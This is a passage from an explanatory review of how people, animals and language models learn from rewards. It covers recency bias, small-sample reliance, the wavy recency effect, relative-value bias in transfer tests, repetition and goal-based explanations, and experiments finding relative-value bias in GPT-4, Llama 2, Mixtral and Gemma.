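The top row shows a small, late return towards A. A plain average of all 16 days would give A 80% of the presses, but the rats gave it only 49% even after 32 days. They could have been recovering their old preference or losing all preference, since either would move A's share from 34% towards 50%. Rats with a steady history kept their preference for a month (second row), which rules out the simplest version of the second explanation.

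The last experiment was meant to separate the two explanations. Recovery should have raised the share for A towards 85%, the average over the whole training, and a loss of preference should have lowered it towards 50%. The share moved towards neither value. Van Allsburg and Shahan note that the two effects might have cancelled out. That would be quite a coincidence at all four delays, so it seems more likely that neither effect occurred. The change in the top row would then still need an explanation.

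For the rats in the top row, a single running average fitted the whole experiment better than the temporal weighting rule did, even when the researchers let the rule's weights fall more steeply as rewards got older. As in Wilson and Collins's simulation, the better fit was misleading, because a running average cannot produce a change during a delay and the rats' preference did change. Most of the data came from the training days, which a running average describes well. The best-fitting learning rate also varied with the reward history, from 0.26 per daily session in the last row to 0.70 in the third, although all the rats were of the same strain and used the same kind of equipment.

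In *The Memory Trace Supporting Lose-Shift Responding Decays Rapidly after Reward Omission*, Gruber and Thapa (2016) found that rats tended to switch after an unrewarded choice, but the memory behind this tendency faded quickly before the next choice. The rats kept switching after losses throughout training, although this was not the best strategy for the task. A rat that seems to ignore its last loss may therefore have waited too long before choosing again.

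A model with several running averages could combine these effects. If one average changes and fades quickly while another changes slowly and lasts, an animal will follow its latest rewards at first and its older ones after a break. *Adaptive learning and decision-making under uncertainty by metaplastic synapses* describes a related model, in which the connections between simulated neurons vary in how readily they change. After 3,000 choices with equal rewards and three sessions of 200 choices with rewards at 9 to 1, the model reproduced the recovery seen in pigeons. Spontaneous recovery is evidence against a single running average, but it does not show that animals remember each visit separately, which the temporal weighting rule assumes.

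### Rare events and small samples

People who learn from experience often choose as if rare outcomes were rarer than they are. One explanation is recency bias, because a rare outcome is usually absent from the last few rounds. Another is that people rely on small samples, recalling a few past rounds, not necessarily the latest, and choosing the option that did better in them.

The earlier task with a sure 0 and an option that pays 1 point nine times in ten and otherwise loses 10 makes the second explanation easy to calculate. Suppose that a player has seen many rounds with complete feedback and recalls n of them at random. For any n up to 10, a single loss among the recalled rounds outweighs all the gains. The player therefore takes the risky option only if every recalled round was a gain, which has the probability

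0.9^n

This probability is 90% if the player recalls one round, 73% for three and 35% for ten. The sure 0 is slightly better on average, so people who recall only a few rounds will usually make the worse choice.

The same habit makes people too cautious when the rare outcome is good. If the risky option pays 10 points one time in ten and otherwise loses 1, it gains 0.1 points on average. A player takes it only if at least one recalled round was a win. The chance of that is 10% if the player recalls one round, 27% for three and 65% for ten.

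When the options are this close, even a large sample can lead to the wrong choice. A player who correctly averages 100 rounds of the first task will still prefer the risky option 45% of the time, because that is the chance of seeing nine or fewer losses. Only a risky-choice rate well above 45% is a sign that players are relying on small samples or favoring recent rewards.

The overall rate cannot tell us which of the two it is. A player with a constant learning rate of 0.5 who always takes the option with the higher estimate will avoid the risky option for about three rounds after each loss. That player takes it on about 72% of rounds, nearly the same as someone who recalls three rounds at random. The difference appears only in the round after a loss:

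| How the player chooses | Takes the risky option overall | Takes it in the round after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls 1 past round at random | 90% | about 90% |
| Last-outcome rule | 90% | never |
| Recalls 3 past rounds at random | 73% | about 73% |
| Running average, learning rate 0.5 | 72% | never |

A running average with strong recency weighting and random recall of small samples can both explain a 73% choice rate, so a researcher who fits only one of these models will miss the other explanation. To choose between them, researchers need to look at what people do in the rounds after a rare event.

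### The wavy recency effect

*Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* analyses a large set of learning experiments and reports how people behave after a risky choice brings a rare success. They are relatively likely to take the risk again in the next round, but this likelihood falls to its lowest point one round later. It then rises for about 15 rounds before it declines again. This pattern fits neither account in its simple form.

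A running average cannot produce this fall and rise, because the weight of a payoff only shrinks with age. Differences between people do not explain the pattern either. If each person's reaction faded steadily, even at different speeds, the average would fade steadily too. Random recall does not explain it either, because it predicts almost no reaction to any single round.

*Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning* (2015) explains the wave by supposing that people look for patterns. A player recalls earlier moments that followed a sequence of outcomes similar to the latest one, and chooses what paid best at those moments. A rare outcome makes the latest sequence unusual, so the player has few similar moments to recall.

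Suppose a player has reached round 50 of the task with the rare 10-point win, has seen every payoff, and compares sequences of four outcomes. If the last four were all ordinary losses, about 30 earlier moments will match, and the chance that the risky option did better than 0 across them is about 59%. If one of the last four was a win, only about three moments will match, and the chance drops to 27%. The player therefore becomes less willing to take the risk after a win, and more willing again once the win is no longer among the last four outcomes. This can look like the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a win is less likely after a recent win, but the player holds no such belief.

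The example produces the fall and the rise but not the high point in the round right after the win. In the 2015 explanation, people also sometimes respond to trends instead of sequences, which could account for the high point. A sequence of four outcomes is also too short to explain a rise that lasts about 15 rounds, so at least some players would have to compare longer sequences.

Rare losses produce a wave under complete feedback but not under partial feedback. *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* attributes such differences to the search for patterns and two other tendencies. One is "surprise triggers change", in which an unexpected outcome, good or bad, makes people more likely to switch. Recency bias would instead make people stay with an option after an unexpectedly good payoff. The other is the hot stove effect, named after a cat that burns itself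 once and then avoids all stoves, including cold ones. The same effect kept the simple averaging program in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' tests away from the best button. Rare losses can therefore have too much influence under partial feedback, even on people who would give them too little weight if they saw every payoff.

Memory for sequences also helps to explain why people and animals who were rewarded only some of the time often keep trying longer after rewards stop than those who were rewarded every time. A running average predicts the reverse. At a learning rate of 0.2, five unrewarded rounds lower an estimate of 1 to 0.33 and an estimate of 0.5 to 0.16, so the player who was always rewarded should still value the option more. Hochman and Erev (2013), in *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis*, found that they could explain their results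 by assuming that people choose what paid best after similar sequences of outcomes. Sequences of four outcomes gave the best fit. Players who were rewarded occasionally have often seen a few failures followed by a success, but players who were always rewarded have no such memories and so no reason to expect the rewards to come back.

On this account, recent outcomes strongly influence people, partly by determining which older experiences they draw on. A person can therefore react sharply to the latest payoff while basing the choice on much earlier rounds.

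## Preferring the option that was better than its alternative

An option's relative value is how its payoffs compared with those of the options offered alongside it. Unlike a recency-weighted estimate, it doesn't depend on the order of the payoffs. If an experimenter shuffles the rounds of a game but keeps the payoffs from each round together, every option still beats its alternative as often as before and by the same average margin. The shuffle may therefore change the choice of a player with recency bias, but not that of a player with only relative-value bias. Pairing the options differently can change their relative values, since the better option in an old pair may be the worse one in a new pair. Each option's recency-weighted estimate stays the same because its own sequence of payoffs hasn't changed.

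Constant payoffs separate the two biases completely. If one pair of machines always pays $15 and $18 and another always pays $21 and $24, a player who has learned the payoffs will estimate the $18 and $21 machines correctly, however heavily they weight the latest round. Recency bias therefore cannot make them prefer the $18 machine to the $21 machine. Payoffs were nearly constant in the transfer test that Hayes and colleagues used, where each machine's payoffs had a standard deviation of only $1. Even a player who remembered only each machine's last payoff would rank the $18 machine above the $21 machine in less than 2% of games.

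A player can have both biases at once. If the player scores each payoff relative to the alternative's payoff and updates with a high constant learning rate, the latest comparisons count most.

### Mixing absolute and relative value

People rarely ignore the size of payoffs altogether, so researchers often describe their valuations as a mixture:

value = (1 − w) × absolute value + w × relative value

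The weight w runs from 0, for a player who considers only average payoffs, to 1, for a player who considers only comparisons. The rule is easiest to use when both values also run from 0 to 1. In the four pairs from Hayes and colleagues, the averages are $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. A machine's absolute value is then its average minus 15, divided by the full range of 21. Its relative value is 1 if it was the winner of its pair and 0 if it was the loser. At a weight of 0.2, three of the machines have these values:

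$18 winner: 0.8 × 3/21 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.31

$21 loser: 0.8 × 6/21 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.23

$33 loser: 0.8 × 18/21 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.69

This player prefers the $18 machine to the $21 machine but not to the $33 machine. In general, the winner gains w from the comparison and loses (1 − w) × gap / range from its lower average, where the gap is the difference between the two averages. The winner therefore comes out ahead when

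w > gap / (gap + range)

Six of the 28 pairings in the transfer test set a winner against a loser that pays more:

| Gap in average payoff | Pairings | Weight needed to prefer the winner |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | 18 and 21, 24 and 27, 30 and 33 | 0.125 |
| $9 | 18 and 27, 24 and 33 | 0.30 |
| $15 | 18 and 33 | 0.42 |

A small weight on relative value is enough to reverse close choices, and the largest gap at which a player still chooses the machine that was better than its alternative gives a rough estimate of that weight. The other 22 pairings are much less informative because, in each, either the same machine is higher on both values or the relative values are equal.

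### Transfer tests in people

In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) tested 60 people with four pairs of symbols. In two pairs, a choice could win €1 or 10 cents, and in the other two it could lose one of those amounts. The better symbol in each pair had the good outcome 75% of the time, and the worse symbol 25% of the time. The transfer test then presented all 28 pairings of the symbols four times each, without feedback.

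The better 10-cent symbol was worth 7.5 cents per choice on average, and the worse €1 symbol was worth 25 cents. Yet people chose the 10-cent symbol in 71% of the test rounds in which it appeared, and the €1 symbol in only 41%. They even chose a symbol that could only lose money more often than one that could only win it (56% of appearances against 42%). The losing symbol had been the better of its pair because it lost 10 cents only a quarter of the time. In both comparisons, people also preferred the lower-value symbol when the two were offered together.

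The preference for the 10-cent symbol has another possible explanation. If winning €1 feels less than three times as good as winning 10 cents, a 75% chance of 10 cents is more attractive than a 25% chance of €1. But a possible loss is worse than a possible gain however people value the amounts, so the preference for the losing symbol is stronger evidence of relative valuation.

When Bavard and colleagues fitted a mixed rule, the average weight on relative value was 0.34 in a group of 20 people who had only partial feedback and 0.58 in a group of 40 who had complete feedback in half of the learning rounds. With payoffs counted in euros, as in their fits, the rule values the better 10-cent symbol above the worse €1 symbol once the weight exceeds about 0.26, so both averages are high enough to produce the reversal. Complete feedback probably raises the weight because it shows people both payoffs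 at once.

A larger experiment by Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri in 2021, with 800 participants split equally among eight versions of the task, supports the same conclusion. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) reanalysed the data. The critical choice was between a symbol with a 25% chance of 10 points and one with a 75% chance of 1 point, worth 2.5 and 0.75 points on average. During learning, the 10-point symbol had been the worse of its pair and the 1-point symbol the better of its pair. People chose the 10-point symbol only 42% of the time. Individual rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, so many people had little or no bias. Some versions also gave feedback during the test, which let people correct their choices, so the average may understate the initial bias.

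In a 2023 experiment by Hayes and Wedell, which Hayes and colleagues later adapted for language models, people preferred one option to another that paid $15 more on average. In the worked example above, a reversal that large requires a weight above 0.42. The bias weakened but did not disappear when the researchers asked people to estimate how much money each option would bring. People therefore seem to keep some knowledge of absolute payoffs but use it only when something directs their attention to it.

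### Why relative coding helps within a set

A relative scale makes small differences easier to act on. In the 10-cent pair, the better symbol earns 5 cents more per choice than the other, compared with 50 cents more in the €1 pair. Under the softmax rule with payoffs in euros and an inverse temperature of 5, a player who uses absolute values takes the better symbol 56% of the time in the 10-cent pair and 92% of the time in the €1 pair. If the player scores the good outcome of each pair as 1 and the bad outcome as 0, the difference between the symbols is 0.5 in both pairs, so the player takes the better one 92% of the time in each.

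The people in Bavard and colleagues' experiments were in between. They chose correctly more often when the stakes were €1 than when they were 10 cents, but only by 10 percentage points in the group with partial feedback and 5 in the group that also had complete feedback. People who gave more weight to relative value did better in the 10-cent pairs during learning and worse in the transfer test. Molinaro and Collins mention a biological reason for a relative scale. Nerve cells can fire only over a limited range, and using all of it for the payoffs at hand makes the differences between them clearer.

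The bias lowers earnings only when options leave their original sets. In the $15-to-$36 example, suppose a player has a weight between 0.42 and 1 and always takes the machine with the higher mixed value. The player picks the wrong machine in all six pairings in the table and earns $798 over the 28 test choices, while a player who knows the averages earns $840. The difference is only 5%, but guessing would earn $714, so the bias loses a third of the $126 that a player could gain over guessing by knowing the averages.

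People seem to start judging symbols on a relative scale as they learn which ones are paired. A purely absolute formula predicted choices better than a purely relative one in the first 40 rounds of a session, but worse in the last 40. Bavard and colleagues had not told participants that the symbols came in fixed pairs, and participants who worked this out tended to weight relative value more heavily. The pairs also alternated throughout, so people could not have just got used to one level of payoff. Understanding the learning task well may therefore make the later mistakes more likely.

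### Transfer tests in animals

The same formula can be applied to the bumblebees that preferred the 15% sugar flower to the 30% flower. These two flowers differed by 15 percentage points, and the four solutions ranged from 10% to 45%, a span of 35 points. The formula gives 15 / (15 + 35), so a weight above 0.3 is enough to produce the preference. Solvi and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion, that bees comparing flowers from different sets remember only how each one ranked. Hayes and colleagues cite a 2010 report by Pompilio and Kacelnik that context could override starlings' memory of absolute payoffs.

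*Reference Point-Dependent Reinforcement Learning in Humans and Rats* (Ferguson, Soukupova and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison between species. The researchers trained people and rats on a rich pair of symbols, A and B, and a poor pair, C and D. People won money and rats won food. The critical test was a choice between B, the worse symbol of the rich pair, and C, the better symbol of the poor pair.

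The rats learned in blocks of nine rounds. In eight of these rounds, they saw a single symbol and its outcome, four times for each symbol of the pair. In the ninth, they chose between the two symbols without seeing an outcome. People in the main experiments chose freely in every learning round and saw both payoffs. Ferguson and colleagues later gave other people the rats' procedure. The figures in their *Supplemental Tables* show how often each group chose C over B at the start of the test:

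| Chance of reward for A, B, C and D | People, free choice | People, equal sampling | Rats, equal sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 50%, 50%, 0% | 83% | 76% | 70% |
| 100%, 62.5%, 37.5%, 0% | 73% | 49% | 67% |
| 87.5%, 50%, 50%, 12.5% | 70% | 60% | 64% |

The first and last rows show a preference between B and C, although both were rewarded equally often. In the middle row, B was clearly better, yet the rats and the people who had chosen freely preferred C. People had been told that the same symbols would return in later games with the same chances of winning, so they had a reason to learn those chances.

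The test gave feedback on the chosen symbol, and choices improved. In the middle row, people who had learned by free choice chose C 73% of the time at first, but 54% of the time over all the test rounds. Rats still chose it 61% of the time over ten sessions.

Even after this correction, people misremembered the chances. When Ferguson and colleagues asked participants to estimate how often each symbol had won, the participants overrated C relative to B by 19 percentage points in the first design and 27 in the second. In the third design the difference was only 4 points, which could be due to chance. Estimating payoffs can correct a choice only if the person remembers them accurately, which may be why asking for expected payoffs only weakened the bias in Hayes and Wedell's experiment.

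*Humans and Rats* (Bordeaux Neurocampus, 2026), a research centre's summary of the study, reports that the formula that best fitted both species compares each reward with the average reward of its pair. In the first design, A and B paid 75% of the time on average, so B was 25 percentage points below its pair's average. C and D paid 25% of the time on average, so C was 25 points above. *Relative value-guided decision-making in rats* (Moreland, 2026) reports that rats also chose by relative value when the options differed in the concentration of a sugar solution rather than in the probability of reward.

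### Repetition as a rival explanation

While learning, people usually choose the better option of a pair more often than the worse one, so a later preference for it could simply come from repeating earlier choices. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025) developed this explanation in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*. They ran nine new tasks with 351 people and reanalysed six published datasets, including both of Bavard and colleagues' 2018 experiments.

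Their formula learns absolute values with the delta rule and adds to each a repetition score, a running record of how often the player has chosen that option from its set. This score works like the choice score in Wilson and Collins's model of persistence. Suppose a player has taken the $18 machine in 90% of its learning rounds and the $21 machine in 10%. Their absolute values are 0.14 and 0.29 on the scale used above, and adding repetition scores of about 0.9 and 0.1 gives totals of 1.04 and 0.39. The player now prefers the $18 machine without ever having compared it with the $15 machine. In an ordinary transfer test, the repetition score leads to almost the same choices as relative value.

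Wagner and colleagues tested the relative-value explanation against the repetition explanation by showing one pair of symbols more often than another. The common pair appeared 50 times, and its symbols won 70% and 50% of the time. The rarer pair appeared 30 times, and its symbols won 70% and 40% of the time. If people chose by relative value, they would prefer the 70% symbol from the rarer pair, which had the larger advantage over its partner. But 71% of the 49 participants chose the 70% symbol from the common pair, as the repetition explanation predicts. In a similar task where both pairs appeared equally often, 73% of 94 people had preferred the symbol with the larger advantage.

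This is the best evidence for repetition, although the number of choices was not the only thing the design changed. Participants had complete feedback, so they saw 50 payoffs from one symbol and 30 from the other, and some may have preferred the symbol they knew better. Wagner and colleagues found that people's estimates varied less for options they had chosen more often.

The repetition formula also gave the best fit in 12 of the 15 datasets and the second-best in the other three. Bavard and colleagues had tested a habit formula on their 2021 data and found that it could not explain the results by itself. Wagner and colleagues suggest that differences in scale may be part of the reason. The repetition score in the habit formula could not exceed 1, while the option values ran up to 7.5. In the critical choice between 2.5 and 0.75 points, a score of at most 1 cannot offset the 1.75-point difference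 unless the formula gives that score its own weight.

The equal-sampling experiments are the most direct evidence against the repetition explanation. Rats and people saw the outcomes of B and C equally often and had to select each equally often in the sampling rounds, yet they still preferred C when the two gave equal rewards. Repetition could still explain this if only free choices build a habit, because the occasional free choices in the equal-sampling procedure would still favour C. Wagner and colleagues have some support for this idea, because their formula fitted data from another experiment better when it ignored rounds in which people could not take the best option. But people had only 8 free choices per pair in the equal-sampling procedure, compared with 32 in the original, and the preference for C in the first design fell only from 83% to 76%. A habit that depended on the number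 of free choices should have weakened more.

The result of the second design is less favorable to the relative-value explanation. The preference for C fell from 73% to 49%, although people had learned the pairs about as accurately as before. Fewer free choices could explain the drop, but so could the change in feedback, since people no longer saw the two payoffs side by side. Most plausibly, relative value and repetition both contribute to people's preferences, in proportions that depend on the task.

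### The reward of reaching a goal

Molinaro and Collins propose a different reason why the better option of a set gains value. People want to pick the best option available, and succeeding feels rewarding in itself, whatever the payoff. In their formula, the player learns from

(1 − w) × payoff + w × goal signal

where the goal signal is 1 if the choice was the best available and 0 otherwise. With two options, this is nearly the same as the mixed rule, because the winner usually gets 1 and the loser 0.

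Choices among three options can be used to distinguish the goal signal from a relative scale based on the range of payoffs. If the options pay 14, 50 and 86 points on average, the middle one is halfway up the range, so its relative value is (50 − 14) / (86 − 14) = 0.5. Its goal signal is 0, the same as the worst option's, because choosing it means missing the best one. The goal explanation therefore predicts a lower value for middling options than the range-based scale does. Molinaro and Collins tested sets with these averages in a new experiment and repeated it with other participants, and their formula described the choices better than the range-based one did.

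The data from 800 people are less clear. The goal formula accounted for an estimated 34% of participants, more than any other, but the range-based formula and win-stay, lose-shift each accounted for 19%. That comparison did not include a repetition formula. When Wagner and colleagues added one, it fitted most of their datasets better than the goal formula, although the goal formula fitted better in one task with three symbols per set and complete feedback.

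The goal explanation also conflicts less with the relative-value explanation than repetition does. A player has to compare payoffs to know whether a choice was the best available, so the resulting preference still depends on relative value. The goal explanation gives a different reason for the comparison and predicts different values for options in the middle of a set.

Language models offer another way to test both explanations. Hayes and colleagues listed the payoffs of both machines in their prompts but left out which machine the model had chosen, and each choice was a separate interaction. The model therefore had no record of earlier choices to repeat, so any relative-value bias under those conditions must have another cause. Hayes and colleagues also dismiss the goal explanation because, they argue, language models have no intrinsic goals. This argument is weaker because it depends on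 an assumption about the models rather than on the design of the experiment. Habit or the satisfaction of a goal could still add to the bias in people.

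## Relative-value bias in language models

In December 2023 and January 2024, Hayes and colleagues used the $15-to-$36 machines to test language models for relative-value bias. Every past payoff was in the prompt, so a model could avoid the bias by averaging each machine's payoffs and choosing the machine with the higher average. They ran the game 30 times with each of four models: OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and two sizes of Meta's open Llama 2 model, 70B and 13B. The prompt asked for a choice without any explanation, so the models could not work out the averages in writing.

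Each pair of machines came up five times in the 20 learning rounds. By the fifth time, GPT-4 Turbo chose the better machine nearly 99% of the time and Llama 2 70B about 82%. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 71%, and Llama 2 13B reached 58%, which is not clearly better than guessing. Hayes and colleagues therefore analysed the transfer test only for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B, since a model that hasn't learned which machine wins a pair can hardly favour it for winning.

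In six of the 28 transfer choices, GPT-4 Turbo chose between the winner of one pair and a loser from another pair that paid more on average. It chose the loser in 13% to 17% of runs when the loser paid $3 more, in 57% of runs for one pairing and 80% for the other when it paid $9 more, and in 90% when it paid $15 more. GPT-4 Turbo was therefore using the size of the payoffs as well as the comparisons. Its choices fit a weight on relative value between about 0.125 and 0.30, based on the thresholds in the previous section. The people in Hayes and Wedell's experiment had a stronger bias, since they still preferred a winner that paid $15 less, although their payoffs varied more from round to round.

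The result for Llama 2 70B is less clear, because it chose the better-paying machine about half the time when the gap was $3. Hayes and colleagues scored each model by subtracting how often it chose the $18, $24 and $30 winners from how often it chose the $21, $27 and $33 losers. A player who knows the averages scores +14 percentage points, one who considers only relative value scores −57, and one who guesses scores 0. GPT-4 Turbo's score was significantly below zero, but Llama 2 70B's was not. A score near zero could come either from guessing or from a mild bias that offsets some knowledge of the averages. Llama 2 70B had usually chosen correctly when the same $3 gap separated two machines in a learning pair, so it could detect a gap of that size, at least when both payoffs were on the same line. A mild bias is therefore plausible, but this test does not establish it.

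### Changing the prompt

Hayes and colleagues repeated the experiment with four variations of the prompt. Two asked the model to think about both machines and give a number for each, either a rating from 1 to 7 of how it felt about the machine or the amount of money it expected the machine to pay. The other two changed only the outcome history. One spelled out each comparison, for example, that machine B had paid $19, which was $4 more than machine E. The other put each payoff on its own line and did not number the rounds.

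The table shows how often each model chose the better-paying machine in the six conflicts, grouped by the gap in average payoff. Where several pairings have the same gap, the table gives the range of their results.

| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo, $3 gap | $9 gap | $15 gap | Llama 2 70B, $3 gap | $9 gap | $15 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain history | 13–17% | 57–80% | 90% | 47–53% | 57–63% | 87% |
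| Rate feelings | 20–30% | 69–70% | 100% | 57–63% | 67–87% | 100% |
| Estimate payoffs | 80–100% | 93–97% | 100% | 80–93% | 93–100% | 97% |
| Comparisons spelled out | 3% | 14–31% | 63% | 10–17% | 17% | 20% |
| One payoff per line | 80–87% | 100% | 100% | 43–53% | 60–80% | 87% |

Asking for expected payoffs nearly removed the bias in both models. A similar instruction only weakened it in people, probably because they had to estimate from memory, while the models had the payoffs in their prompts. The feelings prompt also asked for two numbers but changed GPT-4 Turbo's choices only slightly, so what the model was asked to estimate mattered more than writing something down. The feeling ratings followed relative value, with the better option in one pair rated above a higher-paying option that was the worse one in its own pair.

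Spelling out the comparisons had the opposite effect, even though the models could have calculated them by subtraction. GPT-4 Turbo now chose the better-paying machine in about one run in 30 when the gap was $3. Llama 2 70B, which had shown no clear bias with the plain history, chose the $18 machine over the $33 machine in 24 of 30 runs.

Putting each payoff on its own line made GPT-4 Turbo choose correctly in most of the close conflicts, but it made little difference to Llama 2 70B. This variation also removed the round numbers, so it is not clear which change affected GPT-4 Turbo. Either way, its bias depended on a layout that grouped the payoffs of each pair. This resembles the finding that people weight relative value more heavily when they see both payoffs after each choice.

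### Why recency and habit cannot explain the result

The payoffs in this experiment varied too little for recency bias to produce GPT-4 Turbo's mistakes. If two options' average payoffs differ by $3, a player who remembers only the last payoff from each would choose the worse option less than 2% of the time, because $3 is 2.12 times the standard deviation of the difference between two payoffs, √(1² + 1²) = $1.41. The experimenters rounded payoffs to whole dollars, which sometimes produces ties, and guessing when payoffs tie raises the error rate to about 2.5%.

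In each of its 30 runs, GPT-4 Turbo faced three conflicts with a $3 gap, or 90 in all. A player who looked only at each machine's last payoff would have made about two mistakes, whereas GPT-4 Turbo made about 77. A player with a milder recency bias would average over more payoffs and make even fewer mistakes, so recency weighting can't explain the difference.

Another possible form of recency bias, favouring whichever machine appeared last in the history regardless of what it paid, does not fit GPT-4 Turbo's choices. The learning rounds came in random order, so the $18 machine's last appearance came after the $21 machine's in about half of the runs. A model with this bias would have chosen the better-paying machine about half the time, far more often than GPT-4 Turbo did. The version with one payoff per line is further evidence against recency. It listed the payoffs in the same order, so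 a preference based on order should have remained, but GPT-4 Turbo's bias almost disappeared.

Habit cannot explain the mistakes either, because the models had no record of their past choices to repeat. The experimenters also randomised which machine the question named first, so a preference for the first option would have made the choices less consistent without favouring the winners.

### Five tasks and four models

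In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) extended the test to five tasks. They used a later preview version of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, all at a sampling temperature of 0. Each model played each task 30 times with the plain history and 30 times with the comparisons spelled out, for 1,200 runs in March and April 2024.

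Spelling out the comparisons raised the models' average share of correct choices from 74.6% to 81.5% in the learning phase but lowered it from 77.1% to 73.4% in the transfer test. GPT-4, however, gained nothing during learning because it was already close to perfect in four of the five tasks. Llama 2 70B was slightly more accurate in the transfer test with the comparisons than without them, perhaps because it had learned so little from the plain history.

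The tasks were:

- the €1 and 10-cent gains and losses that Bavard and colleagues had used with people
- two pairs of machines that pay 1 point or nothing, with chances of 10% and 40% in one pair and 60% and 90% in the other
- the $15-to-$36 machines, now with 60 learning rounds
- two pairs and two sets of three, with average payoffs from $14 to $86
- four pairs in which the machine that usually pays more sometimes has the lower average

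In one pair from the last task, one machine always paid $26. The other paid $27 four times in five and $12 otherwise, for an average of $24. Hayes and colleagues counted the second machine as having the better relative value because it paid more in most rounds. The models, like people in an earlier experiment, sometimes preferred such machines to ones with higher averages.

To measure the bias, the researchers calculated how often each model chose the option with the better relative value in the transfer test. They then compared this with an ideal player who always takes the higher average. For the $15-to-$36 machines, 16 pairings set a winner against a loser. The winner pays more in 10 of them, so the ideal rate is 10/16, or 62.5%. A higher rate means that the model sometimes chose a winner that paid less. The next table gives the averages over the four models:

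| Task | Ideal player | Plain history | Comparisons spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses of €1 and 10 cents | 62.5% | 64.3% | 77.6% |
| 1 point or nothing | 75.0% | 73.8% | 78.7% |
| $15 to $36 | 62.5% | 72.1% | 92.6% |
| Sets of two and three | 96.9% | 81.1% | 93.6% |
| Frequent winners with lower averages | 50.0% | 57.7% | 72.1% |

With the plain history, the bias was statistically significant only for the $15-to-$36 machines and the frequent winners. With comparisons, it was significant in every task except the one with sets of three. For the $15-to-$36 machines, a rate of 72.1% means that the models chose wrongly at least 26% of the time in the six conflicts, and a rate of 92.6% means that they did so at least 80% of the time. These are minimums because mistakes in the other ten pairings lower the rate, so the models would have to make more mistakes in the conflicts to reach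 the same rate.

This measure can also miss a bias. Random guessing gives a rate of 50%, so in the first four tasks a model that chooses partly at random can have a relative-value bias and still score below the ideal player. The task with frequent winners avoids this problem because its ideal rate is also 50%.

### Where the bias was weak or absent

The task with sets of three could hardly have revealed the bias, because none of its transfer choices were between an option with a better relative value and one with a higher average. This task also accounted for 1,204 of the study's 1,401 invalid answers.

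The two-pair task did include one such conflict, between the 40% machine, the better of its pair, and the 60% machine, the worse of its pair. The plain history produced no measurable bias there. In *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*, the journal version of the study, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2025) tested whether two pairs were too few to produce the bias. They gave GPT-4 a version of the dollar task with only the two lowest-paying pairs. GPT-4 chose the $21 machine over the $18 machine in one of 57 valid runs, so having only two pairs does not prevent the bias.

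Ties may partly explain the weaker bias, because the more often two machines tie, the less often the history shows one beating the other. If the machines pay independently, the two in a pair give the same payoff in 58% of rounds in the two-pair task and 37.5% of rounds in the euro task. With the dollar machines, ties occur in about 3% of rounds. The bias was weakest in the two-pair task, stronger in the euro task and strongest with the dollar machines. Payoff sizes and instructions also differed among these tasks, so ties are only a possible explanation.

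The two-pair task is also poorly suited to identifying the cause of any bias that appears. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) found in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* that language models learn more from better-than-expected than from worse-than-expected outcomes of their own choices, and that this pattern reverses for options they did not choose. Such a learner can overrate the 40% machine and underrate the 60% machine without comparing either machine's payoffs with those of the machine it was paired with.

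Recency can also produce mistakes in some of these tasks. In the euro task, for example, players choose between a 75% chance of 10 cents and a 25% chance of €1. The 10-cent option's last payoff is higher 56% of the time, and both payoffs are zero another 19% of the time. A player who looks only at the last payoffs and guesses when they tie would therefore choose the 10-cent option about 66% of the time, although it is worth less. Recency also favours machines that win often, since a machine that wins four rounds in five has usually won the latest one. The $15-to-$36 machines therefore provide much stronger evidence of relative-value bias than the tasks with all-or-nothing payoffs.

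### What the fitted formulas add

Hayes and colleagues fitted eight learning formulas to the choices. Half valued each payoff only by its size, and the other half used a mixture of absolute and relative value like the one in the previous section. The mixture formulas usually fitted better, except in the two-pair task. To check the method, the researchers simulated choices from each formula and tried to identify which one had produced them. They picked the right formula 66% of the time, and when they picked the wrong one, they were still almost always right about whether relative value was used.

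In the 2024 version of the study, the average fitted weight on relative value was 0.131 with the plain history and 0.264 with the comparisons spelled out. In the journal version, these figures are 0.109 and 0.257, and the conclusion is unchanged. The averages cover five tasks and four models, so they can be misleading about any one case. A weight of 0.257 would not reverse a $15 gap, but GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral all strongly preferred the $18 machine to the $33 machine when given the comparisons.

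The fits also showed that the models tended to choose the option that the question listed first. At the average fitted value, a model would choose the first of two options with equal estimates about 76% of the time. Because the order was random, this tendency did not create the relative-value bias, but it made the choices less consistent.

GPT-4 was the most accurate of the four models in the transfer test, with 84.7% correct choices, and also had the strongest relative-value bias overall. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the bias may increase with a model's ability, at least up to a point. The evidence for this is weak, because the measure of bias tends to be higher for models that choose consistently, as explained above, and the fitted weights were similar for all four models. GPT-4 was also the only model not reported to prefer the $18 machine to the $33 machine.

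### A model without chat training

All four models had been trained further to follow instructions or hold conversations, partly using human judgements of their answers. To find out whether the bias depends on this training, Hayes and colleagues gave the dollar task to Gemma 7B, a Google model trained only to predict text. The prompt ended partway through a sentence about which machine to choose, and the model completed it with a machine's letter. In each run, Gemma played 40 learning rounds and made the usual 28 transfer choices, with 100 runs for each kind of history.

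When the prompt spelled out the comparisons, Gemma chose the winner of one pair over the loser of another 91% of the time, far above the ideal 62.5%. With the plain history, it did so 61% of the time. The main text calls the bias robust, but an appendix to the 2024 version reports no obvious sign of it with the plain history. Gemma had also learned little about which machines were better from that prompt. The experiment therefore shows the bias in a model without chat training, but only with the prompt that emphasised the comparisons.

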